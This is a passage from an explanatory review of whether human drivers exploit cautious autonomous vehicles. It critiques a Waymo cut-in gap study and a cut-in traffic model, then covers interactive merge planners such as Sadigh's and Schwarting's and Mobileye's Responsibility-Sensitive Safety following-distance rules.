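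TRL's experiment also gave drivers little chance to learn. Each drive lasted a minute or two, so drivers who had read that the cars were cautious had little time to see one back down. TRL suggested testing people after longer exposure to AVs. The repeated games support this, since Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found exploitation only when people repeatedly played the same kind of agent. A simulator study from 2017 is therefore weak evidence about drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix, who have had years to watch robotaxis. Researchers can look for exploitation in those cities by measuring how people drive around robotaxis.

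### Should an AV be easy to recognise?

Some companies and researchers have concluded that AVs should blend in. In 2016, Volvo planned to leave its first 100 test cars in London unmarked because it feared other drivers would bully them (Hsu, 2016, *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*). Liu and colleagues suggest that AVs might need to hide their identity in both appearance and behaviour. One of TRL's participants thought owning a recognisable AV would be frustrating because other drivers would keep cutting in front of it.

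The yielding game shows how hiding AVs among human-driven cars could protect them. Suppose a share f of the cars are AVs that always yield, drivers can't identify them, and human drivers resist in one meeting out of 50. A driver who goes then meets resistance with probability (1 − f)/50. With the earlier payoffs, going is worthwhile once this probability falls below 1/101, which requires f to be above about 50%. Below that share, human drivers' reputation for sometimes resisting protects the AVs too. Above it, drivers push in front of everyone, including other humans, because they can't tell which cars are AVs.

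Karpus and colleagues also worry that if machines pass as people, and we are never sure whether we are dealing with a human, we may start to treat humans as badly as we treat machines. Disguising an AV would also be difficult. Most of TRL's participants could identify the AV even with the less conspicuous sensor, and they got better at it with practice. People will also recognize a car that waits much longer than a person would at every stop sign, whatever it looks like.

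There are also safety reasons for marking AVs. Liu cites figures showing that more than 60% of AV crashes were rear-end collisions, whereas conventional cars were hit from behind in only 14% of their crashes. He thinks the AVs probably behaved in ways that the drivers behind did not expect. If AVs were visibly marked, those drivers could leave more room, and someone at a four-way stop could know not to rely on a wave or a glance. Some of TRL's participants wanted AVs to be easier to recognise and suggested a standard colour, a luminous finish or a distinctive pattern.

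Whether marking AVs invites exploitation probably depends on how the marked cars drive. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, drivers were more careful around AVs that they could recognise and that drove aggressively. A firm that makes its cars more assertive therefore has a reason to keep them recognisable, while a firm whose cars always yield has a reason to hide them. A standard colour for all AVs would remove that choice. Drivers who learned to push in front of cars that always yield would then try it with the assertive ones too, at least until they could tell the fleets apart.

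## Drivers who cut in front of Waymo cars

Waymo's cars record the traffic around them, so researchers can also measure how drivers behave outside experiments. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used these recordings to compare cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars with cut-ins in front of human-driven ones. Drivers left about 2 metres less space in front of the Waymo cars. The paper suggests that drivers may be exploiting the Waymo cars, but the recordings fit other explanations at least as well.

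### Two metres less

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the company released in 2021. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset as more than 100,000 clips from six US cities, each 20 seconds long. The clips track the surrounding traffic as well as the Waymo car. Alhuraish's team used 9.1-second versions and kept the 25,906 in which the Waymo car held a speed of at least 5 metres per second (18 km/h) for five seconds. The team's abstract calls these highway scenarios, but that minimum speed is low for a highway, and the sample also includes arterial roads.

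A program then searched the clips for cut-ins in front of a target vehicle, which was either the Waymo car or any other vehicle within 75 metres of it. Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars and in front of other vehicles therefore come from the same recordings. The program counted a cut-in when a moving car no more than 25 metres away crossed from the next lane into the target's lane and ended up ahead of the target, near the middle of the lane. The car also had to move sideways at a minimum speed and complete the lane change in 0.5 to 6 seconds. The gap is the distance from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the target when the first car crosses into the lane.

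| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| All gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| How much faster it was than the car behind (median) | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Speed the car behind lost in the next 2 seconds (median) | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

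The difference between the median gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸), but it is small compared with how much the gaps vary. If we picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo car would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars also happened at higher speeds, which makes a short gap more worrying. Judging from the medians, a Waymo car would cover the gap in roughly 0.6 seconds and a human-driven car in about 1 second. Speed alone doesn't account for the difference in gaps. When the researchers compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was still shorter in front of Waymo cars (7.51 metres across 291 cut-ins) than in front of human-driven cars (9.25 metres across 1,007).

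The shares in the table fit less well with exploitation. Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymo car, whereas we would expect more of them if drivers were generally readier to push in front of an AV. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's reliable braking stops gaps from getting that short. The gaps in front of Waymo cars may also have varied less. The 95% confidence interval for their median is only 0.37 metres wide, compared with 0.85 metres for the human-driven cars, even though the human figure is based on more than four times as many cut-ins, so the Waymo gaps must bunch closely around the median. That would make sense if one company's cars, running similar software, leave similar spaces, while human drivers range from tailgaters to people who leave large gaps.

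Tracking errors may also add to the spread. Waymo knows precisely where its own car is, so when a driver cuts in front of it, only the other car's position is an estimate. When one human driver cuts in front of another, both positions are estimates, and the two cars may be 75 metres from the Waymo car recording them.

### Was the gap closing?

A driver who exploits an AV takes space because the AV will give way, so it matters whether the Waymo cars had to give way when drivers cut in front of them. In 91.4% of these cut-ins, the gap between the cars was steady or growing. The Waymo car was catching up in only 61 cases, so the researchers could calculate a time to collision only for those.

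The paper is inconsistent on this point. According to one passage, the 91.4% arose because the Waymo car was travelling at least as fast as the car that cut in, which would mean that most gaps were shrinking. But the median car cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, which would be impossible if the Waymo car were at least as fast nine times out of ten. If the speeds are right, most of the gaps were growing.

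A gap of 7.58 metres that widens at 6.9 km/h, or 1.9 metres per second, reaches 9.5 metres after one second and 11.4 metres after two. This looks like ordinary overtaking, in which a driver passes a slower car, moves in and keeps pulling away. It is still somewhat risky, because the Waymo car would have little room if the other driver braked hard in the first second. But the manoeuvre doesn't depend on the Waymo car giving way. The median Waymo car slowed by 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, a deceleration of about 0.3 metres per second squared, which a human driver could produce by easing off the accelerator.

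Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger speed difference in the opposite way, arguing that drivers approach the AV at a higher closing speed because they expect it to accommodate them. The faster car does close on the AV while it is behind, but once it is in front, its extra speed makes the gap safer.

The paper also reconstructs one cut-in that looks much more like exploitation, or perhaps a misjudgement. The driver starts to move across 12 metres ahead of the Waymo car, enters its lane with a gap of 7.6 metres and then brakes. By the end of the lane change, the gap is 5 metres and the Waymo car is closing at 4.4 metres per second, which would lead to a collision in 1.1 seconds. The Waymo car slows down, and three seconds later the danger has passed. The paper calls this event representative, but the Waymo car was already closing when the driver entered its lane, which happened in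 fewer than one in ten cases.

The reported distances are also inconsistent. The paper defines the minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper separation during the whole lane change. That period includes the moment of entry, so the median minimum distance cannot be larger than the median entry gap. Yet the reported median minimum is 12.10 metres for the Waymo cars, whose median entry gap is 7.58 metres, and 13.21 metres for the human-driven cars, whose median entry gap is 9.57 metres. The program may have measured the minimum between the centres of the cars, which would add about a car's length, but this is a guess.

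The discrepancy matters because the main result is a difference of less than half a car's length, which a mistake in locating the bumpers could create or hide. On the minimum-distance measure, the two groups differ by only 1.1 metres.

### Different spaces on different roads

The entry gap measures the distance to the car behind after a driver moves in, but not how much space was available. One driver might squeeze into 15 metres between two cars, while another has 60 metres and moves in just ahead of the car behind. If both end up 8 metres in front of that car, the program records the same gap. It also leaves out the gaps that drivers turned down, and without those nobody can estimate the smallest gap they would accept.

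If Waymo's cars leave more room in front of them, that could explain the whole result. A driver moving into a large space can cut in immediately after passing and keep accelerating, while a driver moving into a tight one has to match the speed of traffic and settle somewhere in the middle of the space. Larger spaces would therefore lead to shorter gaps behind the driver and larger speed differences, as in the recordings. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the AV's following distance may have this effect and that they can't separate it from what drivers intended.

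Whether AVs leave more room than human drivers seems to depend on their speed. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) fitted a standard car-following model to millions of four-second segments from several sets of recordings. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), AVs followed at longer time headways than human drivers did (time headway is the number of seconds between one vehicle and the next passing the same point). At 20 and 30 metres per second, the AVs' headways were shorter. The median cut-in in front of a Waymo car happened at about 14 metres per second, which is between the 10 metres per second at which AVs left more room and the 20 at which they left less.

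Lyu and colleagues also warn that the roads may explain part of this pattern. High-speed AV recordings come largely from highways and low-speed ones often come from other places, so differences between roads are mixed into the comparison between AVs and people. Alhuraish's speed-matched check has the same weakness, because a car doing 50 km/h may be on an open city street or a congested freeway, and drivers change lanes differently on each. The human-driven targets could also be several lanes away from the Waymo car, in denser or lighter traffic. A better comparison would match the road, the traffic and the available space as well as the speed.

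The clips also don't show how often people cut in front of AVs. Waymo chose them by searching a much larger collection for interesting events, including lane changes, merges, close encounters and hard acceleration, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Alhuraish's team found 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human-driven cars and thought the AV's larger following gap might give drivers fewer opportunities, but a larger gap should give them more. The simpler explanation is that each clip has only one Waymo car but often many other vehicles. The Waymo cars may well have had more cut-ins per car, but we can't tell from clips chosen for their lane changes.

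### Who was driving, and when

Although the study appeared in May 2026, its data are more than five years old. According to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025), Waymo has added maps, sensor readings and other material to the dataset since 2021 but has kept the same clips. The clips show how Waymo's cars drove before 2021, when most drivers in the six cities had little chance to learn what an AV would do.

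Waymo says the data mix manual and autonomous driving without labels, and that researchers cannot use them to evaluate how its vehicles perform in real life. Some of the 706 cut-ins "in front of the AV" may therefore have been in front of a Waymo car driven by a human, and nobody outside the company can tell which. A person was probably also at the wheel during much of the autonomous driving, since Waymo offered driverless rides to the public only in the Phoenix area at the time.

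The manually driven clips would matter little if other drivers saw the sensors on the roof and expected the car to drive timidly. But if they were responding to how the car moved, those clips would make the comparison less clear, and the real effect of the software could be larger than 2 metres.

Zhang and colleagues checked the dataset against newer recordings of driverless robotaxis, which they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix and nearby Chandler in January 2023. They compared how the cars pulled away from traffic lights, followed other vehicles and changed lanes. In all three situations, the behaviour in Phoenix fell outside the range found in Waymo's clips, which had too few short headways and too little abrupt braking. One likely reason is that Waymo smooths the clips, using later frames as well as earlier ones to estimate each vehicle's position, which can remove sudden movements.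 The software, roads and measuring equipment also differed, so Zhang's team does not attribute the differences to smoothing alone. Whatever the cause, researchers need newer recordings to study how people treat robotaxis in 2026.

### Trusting the brakes

Alhuraish and colleagues offer a second explanation for the shorter gaps. Drivers may have noticed that AVs slow down smoothly and reliably, and so may feel comfortable with less room, without meaning to take advantage of them. If so, they have judged the risk correctly. Engineers have to plan for short gaps under either explanation, but the two lead to different predictions about what would happen if AVs began to contest more cut-ins. Drivers who had been taking advantage of the AVs should back off, while those who merely trusted the brakes should keep leaving the same gap as long as the braking stayed smooth.

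Studies of people driving behind AVs slightly favour the second explanation. Alhuraish and colleagues report that people followed AVs more closely than human-driven cars both in Waymo's recordings, analysed by Wen and colleagues, and in a field experiment by Rahmati and colleagues. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reports that Zhang, Masoud and Masoud found the same in recordings from Lyft's AVs, where headways also varied less. Drivers gain nothing at the AV's expense by following it closely, so doing so suggests that they trust it not to brake suddenly. That trust may be misplaced, given how often people run into the back of AVs.

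An AV's appearance seems to matter too. In field experiments by Zhao and colleagues, also summarised by Chung and colleagues, people followed AVs differently only when they could recognise them. This suggests that drivers responded to what they believed about the car as well as to how it moved.

The Dutch field test by Soni and colleagues avoids several problems of the Waymo data because the same people met both kinds of vehicle in the same place. The "AV" secretly had a human driver, so the smaller gaps in front of it probably reflect what people believed about the car. Alhuraish and colleagues report that Soni's team attributed these gaps to people exploiting a defensive car. However, Chung and colleagues note that the test found no significant difference in how people followed the two vehicles. This small experiment fits the exploitation explanation better than the car-following studies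 do, and it remains the best direct evidence that drivers leave less room in front of a car because they think it is an AV.

Chung and colleagues also studied lane changes in the Waymo dataset. They looked at how drivers moved across, whereas Alhuraish's team had measured the room drivers left. An algorithm sorted 7,636 lane changes into two groups using ten measurements, such as duration, angle and sideways speed. Lane changes in the group the researchers called cooperative took 4.6 seconds on average and crossed the lane at an angle of 4.1 degrees. Those in the other group, which they called defective, took 3.6 seconds and crossed at 6.3 degrees.

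Human drivers made quick, sharp lane changes slightly less often when moving in ahead of a Waymo car than ahead of another human driver, though we might expect the opposite if they were bullying the Waymo cars. By the paper's counts, 61.4% of drivers who moved in ahead of a Waymo car did so in the gentler way, compared with 56.9% ahead of another human driver. This doesn't refute Alhuraish's result, because a gentle lane change can still end close to the car behind. Chung's team also regards the study mainly as a demonstration of a method, because of the inaccuracies in the dataset.

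The lane changes that Alhuraish's program detected had a median duration of only 0.6 seconds, barely more than the 0.5-second minimum. The program started timing when the car crossed into the new lane, so its figures should be shorter than Chung's, but a car moving sideways at 1 metre per second covers only 60 centimetres in 0.6 seconds. Either the program timed a small part of each manoeuvre, or many of the movements it detected weren't ordinary lane changes.

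### The exploitation window

In *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, Song (2026) assumes that drivers exploit AVs and models how this would affect traffic. In the model, a human driver who wants to move into the next lane to gain speed knows that an AV behind the gap will brake, but assumes that a human driver there will hold their speed. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, knowing how the other will respond.

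Song gave a simulated driver these beliefs and had a computer search for the best manoeuvre. The driver accepted gaps as small as 12 metres in front of an AV but needed about 23 metres in front of a human. Song calls the range between these distances the exploitation window, because a driver who finds an 18-metre gap, for example, will cut in front of an AV but not a human.

The next step is to work out how often such gaps occur. For the traffic simulation, Song rounded the lower limit down to 10 metres and set the upper limit at 30 metres, the gap needed for a normal lane change. If a is the lower limit and r the upper one, the probability that a random gap falls between them is:

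P = e^(−λa) − e^(−λr), where λ = ρ/(1 − ρL)

Here ρ is the number of vehicles per metre of road and L is the length of a vehicle. The formula assumes that gaps follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, in which shorter gaps are more common than longer ones.

Suppose there are 30 vehicles per kilometre, each 5 metres long. Then ρ is 0.03, λ is 0.03/0.85 ≈ 0.035, and the average gap is 28.3 metres. About 70% of gaps are longer than 10 metres and 35% are longer than 30 metres, so P is about 0.36. More than a third of the gaps would be long enough to tempt a driver who expects the AV to brake, but too short for a normal lane change. With the computed limits of 12 and 23 metres, P falls to 0.21, so the rounding makes a considerable difference.

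Exploitation also needs a human driver and an AV to meet. Song therefore multiplies P by the share of human-driven cars and the share of AVs, a product that is largest, at 0.25, when each share is half. In the simulation, a road with 50% AVs could carry about 1,300 vehicles an hour, 7% fewer than the 1,400 with human drivers only. Capacity was lowest at about 45% AVs and exceeded the human-only level only when AVs made up more than 85% of the traffic. Queues also spread backwards faster.

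That loss depends heavily on how long one cut-in disturbs the cars behind, which Song set at 20 seconds. With 5 seconds, the loss is about 1%. The loss would also be very small with as few AVs as there are today. If one car in a hundred were an AV, the product of the AV and human shares would be 0.0099, about 4% of its maximum, so a 7% loss would shrink to roughly 0.3%.

Song's model uses no traffic recordings. Its proof that exploitation will occur assumes that drivers accept smaller gaps in front of AVs, and the computer search found a difference because Song programmed the simulated driver to assume that AVs always yield and people never do. In real traffic, AVs and human drivers differ less in how often they yield. In the lane changes that Chung and colleagues analysed, 33% of Waymo cars fell into the group that slowed markedly to let a human driver in, but so did about 25% of human drivers.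 Half of the human-driven cars in Alhuraish's study had someone move in less than 9.57 metres ahead of them, while Song's simulated driver requires 23 metres. Those cars were mostly on slower roads than the one in the model, where traffic can reach 108 km/h, but they show that people do cut in front of each other at short distances. Song's simulation leaves such cut-ins out of the all-human traffic, which makes the AVs look worse by comparison.

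A simulation by Chung and colleagues gives a more hopeful forecast because it makes a different assumption about learning. Its drivers repeatedly change lanes around each other and tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Cooperation increased over time whether AVs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic. The payoffs came from the Waymo recordings and share their faults, and AVs could copy only other AVs while people copied other people. Both this model and the previous one show only what follows if drivers learn in a particular way, so we can't use them to tell whether real drivers will learn to push in.

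AVs can also change traffic flow when nobody cuts in. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, which left out lane changes, AVs reduced the flow at 10 metres per second because they kept longer headways than human drivers. At 20 and 30 metres per second, AVs increased the flow, but it fell more sharply once the road became too crowded. In some low-speed simulations with many AVs in a row, small changes in speed grew to about 3.5 times their original size as they passed down a line of 100 vehicles. A city whose roads carried fewer cars after robotaxis arrived would have to rule out these effects before blaming drivers who cut in.

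### More room or less?

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs keep at least 2 metres of extra room when they might meet a cut-in. They argue that an AV designed to start braking at the typical human gap of 9.57 metres might not react to one of 7.58 metres. But a car that brakes whenever the gap is below 9.57 metres would also brake at 7.58 metres. The extra room would still give the AV more time to brake gently, but it would also leave more space for the next driver to move into.

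Song suggests that AVs should instead follow less than 12 metres behind the car ahead where cut-ins are common, and sometimes refuse to let a driver in. In a slow queue, 12 metres is plenty. At the model's top speed of 108 km/h, an AV would cover that distance in 0.4 seconds, so following that closely would be tailgating. On a fast road, an AV would have to discourage cut-ins in some other way, for example by holding its speed for a moment when a driver starts to drift across. That works only if the driver notices and drops back, so the AV has to be ready to brake.

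## Merging and planners that count on the other driver's reaction

An AV already in its lane can discourage a cut-in by holding its speed. An AV on a slip road that is about to end needs a gap to merge into, and in dense traffic it will get one only if another driver makes room. Its designers have to decide how far its plan should depend on that happening.

### The freezing robot problem

A traditional planner first predicts where every other car will be over the next few seconds, then looks for a path that avoids them all. Suppose the cars in the lane the AV is joining are travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with 12 metres between bumpers. If each car's predicted speed could be off by 1 metre per second, then after five seconds the car at the front of a gap could be 5 metres further back than expected, and the car at the rear 5 metres further forward. Only 2 metres of the gap are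 certain to be free, which is too short for the 5-metre AV. The same is true of every other gap, so the AV stops at the end of the slip road and waits.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. The research began with robots moving among pedestrians, but cars in dense traffic have the same problem.

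Better predictions don't solve the problem. A perfect forecast would let the AV use the full 12 metres, but that leaves only 3.5 metres in front and 3.5 metres behind, about a third of a second at that speed. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot with perfect predictions of everyone's path would take drastic evasive action if its planning didn't account for their cooperation. The two-step planner treats the path of the car behind as fixed, but that driver may drop back once the AV starts to move across.

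Ignoring cooperation can also be less safe. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) report in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds: the Case for Cooperation* that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their own, which had one. Those robots were among pedestrians, but a car that stops at the end of a slip road is also dangerous, because it must then join moving traffic from a standstill.

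### Edging in and taking turns

People get into a full lane by edging towards it and watching how the drivers there respond. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, trace one such merge in recordings from US Highway 101. Two seconds in, one driver is trying to merge, but a second driver, in the next lane, is not leaving enough room. By five seconds, the second driver has dropped back, widening the gap. The first driver moves in, and the second closes up again.

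When a lane ends in slow traffic, a norm can make the other driver's reaction easier to predict. In a zipper merge, drivers use both lanes up to the closure and then alternate, with each driver in the continuing lane letting one car in. The Highway Code recommends this practice, which it calls merging in turn. An AV in the closing lane can reasonably expect the next driver to make room, unless that driver has just let somebody else in. An AV in the continuing lane should let one car in and then close the gap. If it stops for every car that tries to merge, it holds up the people behind it and gives drivers in the closing lane a reason to look for AVs to merge in front of.

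The norm doesn't hold everywhere. Where drivers usually merge early, they may regard a car that goes all the way to the closure as jumping the queue and refuse to let it in. The AV then has to edge in and see whether anyone yields, as human drivers do.

### Sadigh's planner

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that accounts for the other driver's reaction when it chooses an action. Dorsa Sadigh sets out the full method in her Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017).

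She starts with a game between two drivers who each want something and don't know exactly what the other wants. Solving that game would take far too long, and she argues that people don't solve games in everyday tasks anyway. So she simplifies it. The human driver sees what the AV is about to do and picks the best response, and the AV chooses its actions knowing this:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

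u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here x is the current position and speed of both cars, u_R is the AV's steering and acceleration over a short period, and u_H is the human's. The reward functions R_R and R_H score how good the outcome is for the AV and for the human. The AV carries out only the first step of its plan, then observes again and replans.

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. The AV edges e metres over the lane marking, and the human slows by s metres per second. The human's reward is −s² − (4e − s)², where the first term is the annoyance of losing speed and the second is the discomfort of going too fast with a car partly in the lane. The human's best choice is s = 2e. The AV's reward is s − 2e², which rises as the human slows and falls as the AV moves further over the marking.

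If the planner treats s as fixed, the best choice of e is zero, and the AV stays where it is. If the planner instead uses s = 2e, the AV's reward becomes 2e − 2e², which is highest at e = 0.5. The AV then edges half a metre across, and the human slows by 1 metre per second.

In real driving, the planner has to search through many possible combinations of steering and acceleration, so it needs to know how a small change in its own plan would change the human's best response. Sadigh gets this from the fact that the human's reward is at a peak when the response is optimal:

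∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

In the small example, the second derivative of the human's reward with respect to s is −4 and the mixed derivative is 8, so the formula gives the correct value, 2. The search can then improve the AV's plan in small steps, in close to real time.

The planner also needs the human's reward function, which it learns through inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people seem to want from what they do. Sadigh assumed that drivers care about five things: staying on the road, keeping to the middle of the lane, driving close to the speed limit, pointing along the road and not hitting anyone. The reward is a weighted sum of these. The method models the probability of a manoeuvre as rising exponentially with its reward, and finds the weights that make the recorded driving most likely. All the recordings came from one person driving in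 a simulator.

A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares their planner's merge with a traditional planner's. The traditional planner treats the human driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind the other car, while theirs merges ahead of it because it predicts that the driver will brake.

### Ten drivers and a car that backs up

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers in a simple simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and an overhead view of the road. In each of three scenarios, she compared two AVs. One just tried to make progress without crashing, and the other also got a reward for affecting the human driver in a particular way.

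When the AV was rewarded for slowing the human down, it merged in front, and participants drove significantly more slowly. When it was rewarded for moving the human sideways, it blocked two lanes, and participants went round it on whichever side it had left open. At a junction, the AV was rewarded if the human went first, and significantly more people did. Participants' responses shifted in the direction the AV was rewarded for, though not exactly as the learned model predicted.

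At the junction, the AV got people to go first by backing up slightly, though nobody had programmed this as a signal. Reversing makes a collision less likely if the human goes, so going becomes the human's best response, and the planner's search therefore selects reversing. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the planner also makes the car inch forward at junctions to find out whether it can go through. Google's engineers deliberately programmed similar creeping, as described earlier, but here it came out of the optimisation.

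In Sadigh's model, the human goes because the way is clear. A real driver might also understand the AV's reversing as an invitation, which would make it work better than the model predicts. But the planner considers only one human at a time. On a real street, there may be another car right behind the AV, and its driver will not want the AV to reverse.

The study shows that software can influence drivers who have no particular reason to resist. Nobody could get hurt, participants had little time to work out what the AV was doing, and the ten participants were too few to include many unusual drivers.

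### Finding out who is in the other car

A reward function learned from one person won't fit everyone. Some drivers will never brake to let a car in, and others are looking at their phones. Sadigh and her colleagues therefore extended the planner so that the AV could test the other driver by edging towards their lane or braking slightly. The AV then uses the response to update its estimate of that driver.

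Suppose the AV estimates a 50% chance that the driver is paying attention. It also estimates that if it edges over, an attentive driver will slow down 90% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time. If it edges over and the driver slows, the probability that they are attentive rises to 90%. If they don't slow, it falls to 10%. Had the AV stayed in the middle of its lane, both kinds of driver would have carried on as before, and the probability would have stayed at 50%. In simulations and a user study, testing drivers this way identified their driving style significantly more accurately than just watching them. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows the AV giving up a merge when the other driver seems distracted.

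Schwarting's team estimated something else about the driver, namely how much they care about other people's progress. Psychologists call this social value orientation and express it as an angle φ, which determines how much weight someone gives to their own reward and to the other person's:

utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward)

A driver with an angle φ of 0° is purely selfish, one at 45° counts both people equally, and one at 90° is purely altruistic. A driver at −45° wants to come out ahead of the other person. If letting a car in takes 1 point from a driver and gives the other driver 2, it is worth doing when 2 sin φ is greater than cos φ, or φ is above about 27°. In laboratory studies, roughly 40% of people are close to selfish and 50% give real weight to others, so a planner that assumes everyone is selfish will often be wrong.

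The software predicts how the driver would move at each of several angles and picks the angle that best matches what the driver does. It then predicts both cars' paths, assuming that each driver is responding to the other, without assigning either the role of going first. Schwarting and his colleagues tested these predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic on Highway 101.

| How the software modelled the drivers | Squared error in relative position |
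|---|---|
| Each treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| They respond to each other, and all are selfish | 0.95 |
| They respond to each other, with the fixed angle that fits best | 0.82 |
| They respond to each other, with an angle updated as they drive | 0.75 |

The last row shows the 25% improvement that the paper reports. This is a reduction in squared error, so the typical error in distance fell by about 13%. Most of the gain came from the social preferences, since letting selfish drivers respond to each other reduced the squared error by only 5%.

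The angle seems to describe a driver's current behavior more than their character. In the merge described above, the estimate for the second driver went from selfish to cooperative and back to selfish within seconds. A driver taking turns in a zipper merge would produce much the same pattern by letting one car in and then closing the gap. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but that may be because the merging drivers' lane was ending.

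The team tested the AV's own driving only in simulation. In one scenario, the AV waited to turn left across traffic while two selfish drivers went past, then turned in front of a third who slowed down. Waiting for the road to clear completely might have taken a long time.

### Learning from recordings instead

Many newer systems don't use a hand-written list of what drivers care about. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that many simulators, and a growing number of AVs on the road, now rely on methods such as world models, reinforcement learning and imitation learning. World models are learned simulators that predict how a scene will develop. In the simplest kind of imitation learning, engineers train a network to reproduce the steering, acceleration and braking a human used in each recorded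 situation. If drivers in the recordings edged into gaps, the network can learn to do the same without anyone defining courtesy or selfishness.

A recording of a merge shows how the other driver reacted, but not how the same driver would have reacted to a firmer or more hesitant merge. That missing information matters most in merging because the AV's movement is supposed to change what the other driver does. A network can learn that drivers tend to drop back when a car moves into their lane, but it may learn only that they drop back around the time of a merge, without learning what makes them do so.

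Testing such systems is difficult for the same reason. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular simulators usually control the surrounding cars with simple rules or replay recorded traffic. A replayed car can't drop back for an AV that wasn't in the original recording. An AV that edges in as a person would may hit it, while one that freezes at the end of the slip road finishes the test without a collision. A useful simulator needs surrounding drivers who react realistically, so its builders face the same problem that Sadigh and Schwarting were trying to solve.

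### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An AV needs a limit on how much it relies on other drivers, however it predicts their behavior. Three researchers at Mobileye, an Intel-owned developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that engineers can check mathematically. Under its five rules, an AV must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right-of-way as "given, not taken," must be careful where it can't see far, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

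Under this last rule, an AV with legal priority still may not drive into someone who fails to yield. The rule doesn't necessarily reward drivers who push in, because the AV doesn't have to give up its turn immediately. It can hold its speed for as long as it can still stop, which is the early resistance described in the first section.

RSS also lets an AV inconvenience people. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which an AV could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, and reject it because the AV would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving, and points out that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. RSS doesn't specify when an AV should be assertive, so engineers could use it to check the plans that a system like Sadigh's produces.

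The rule about hitting people from behind requires a minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes only at b, while the front car brakes at B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. During its response time, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second. It then needs 16²/8 = 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in 15²/16 ≈ 14.1 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

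This gap, the smallest that RSS treats as safe for an AV, is 1.7 seconds of driving, which is not excessive but is enough to attract cut-ins. A 5-metre car that moves into the middle of it has about 10.3 metres both in front and behind. To a driver in the next lane, that is an ordinary opening, since the median gap in a cut-in ahead of a human-driven car was 9.57 metres in the Waymo recordings discussed earlier.

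Once that driver has moved in, the AV is too close. Under the paper's basic rule for cars in a single lane, the AV must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the distance is safe again. If the other driver is also doing 54 km/h, the AV has to slow to about 42 km/h in less than a second of braking. The passenger loses only about a second of travel time, but both the passenger and the driver behind will notice the braking.

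The distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| The AV takes 1 second to respond | 38.1 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| The AV will brake at 6 m/s² or more | 15.0 m |
| The AV will brake at 8 m/s² or more | 9.7 m |

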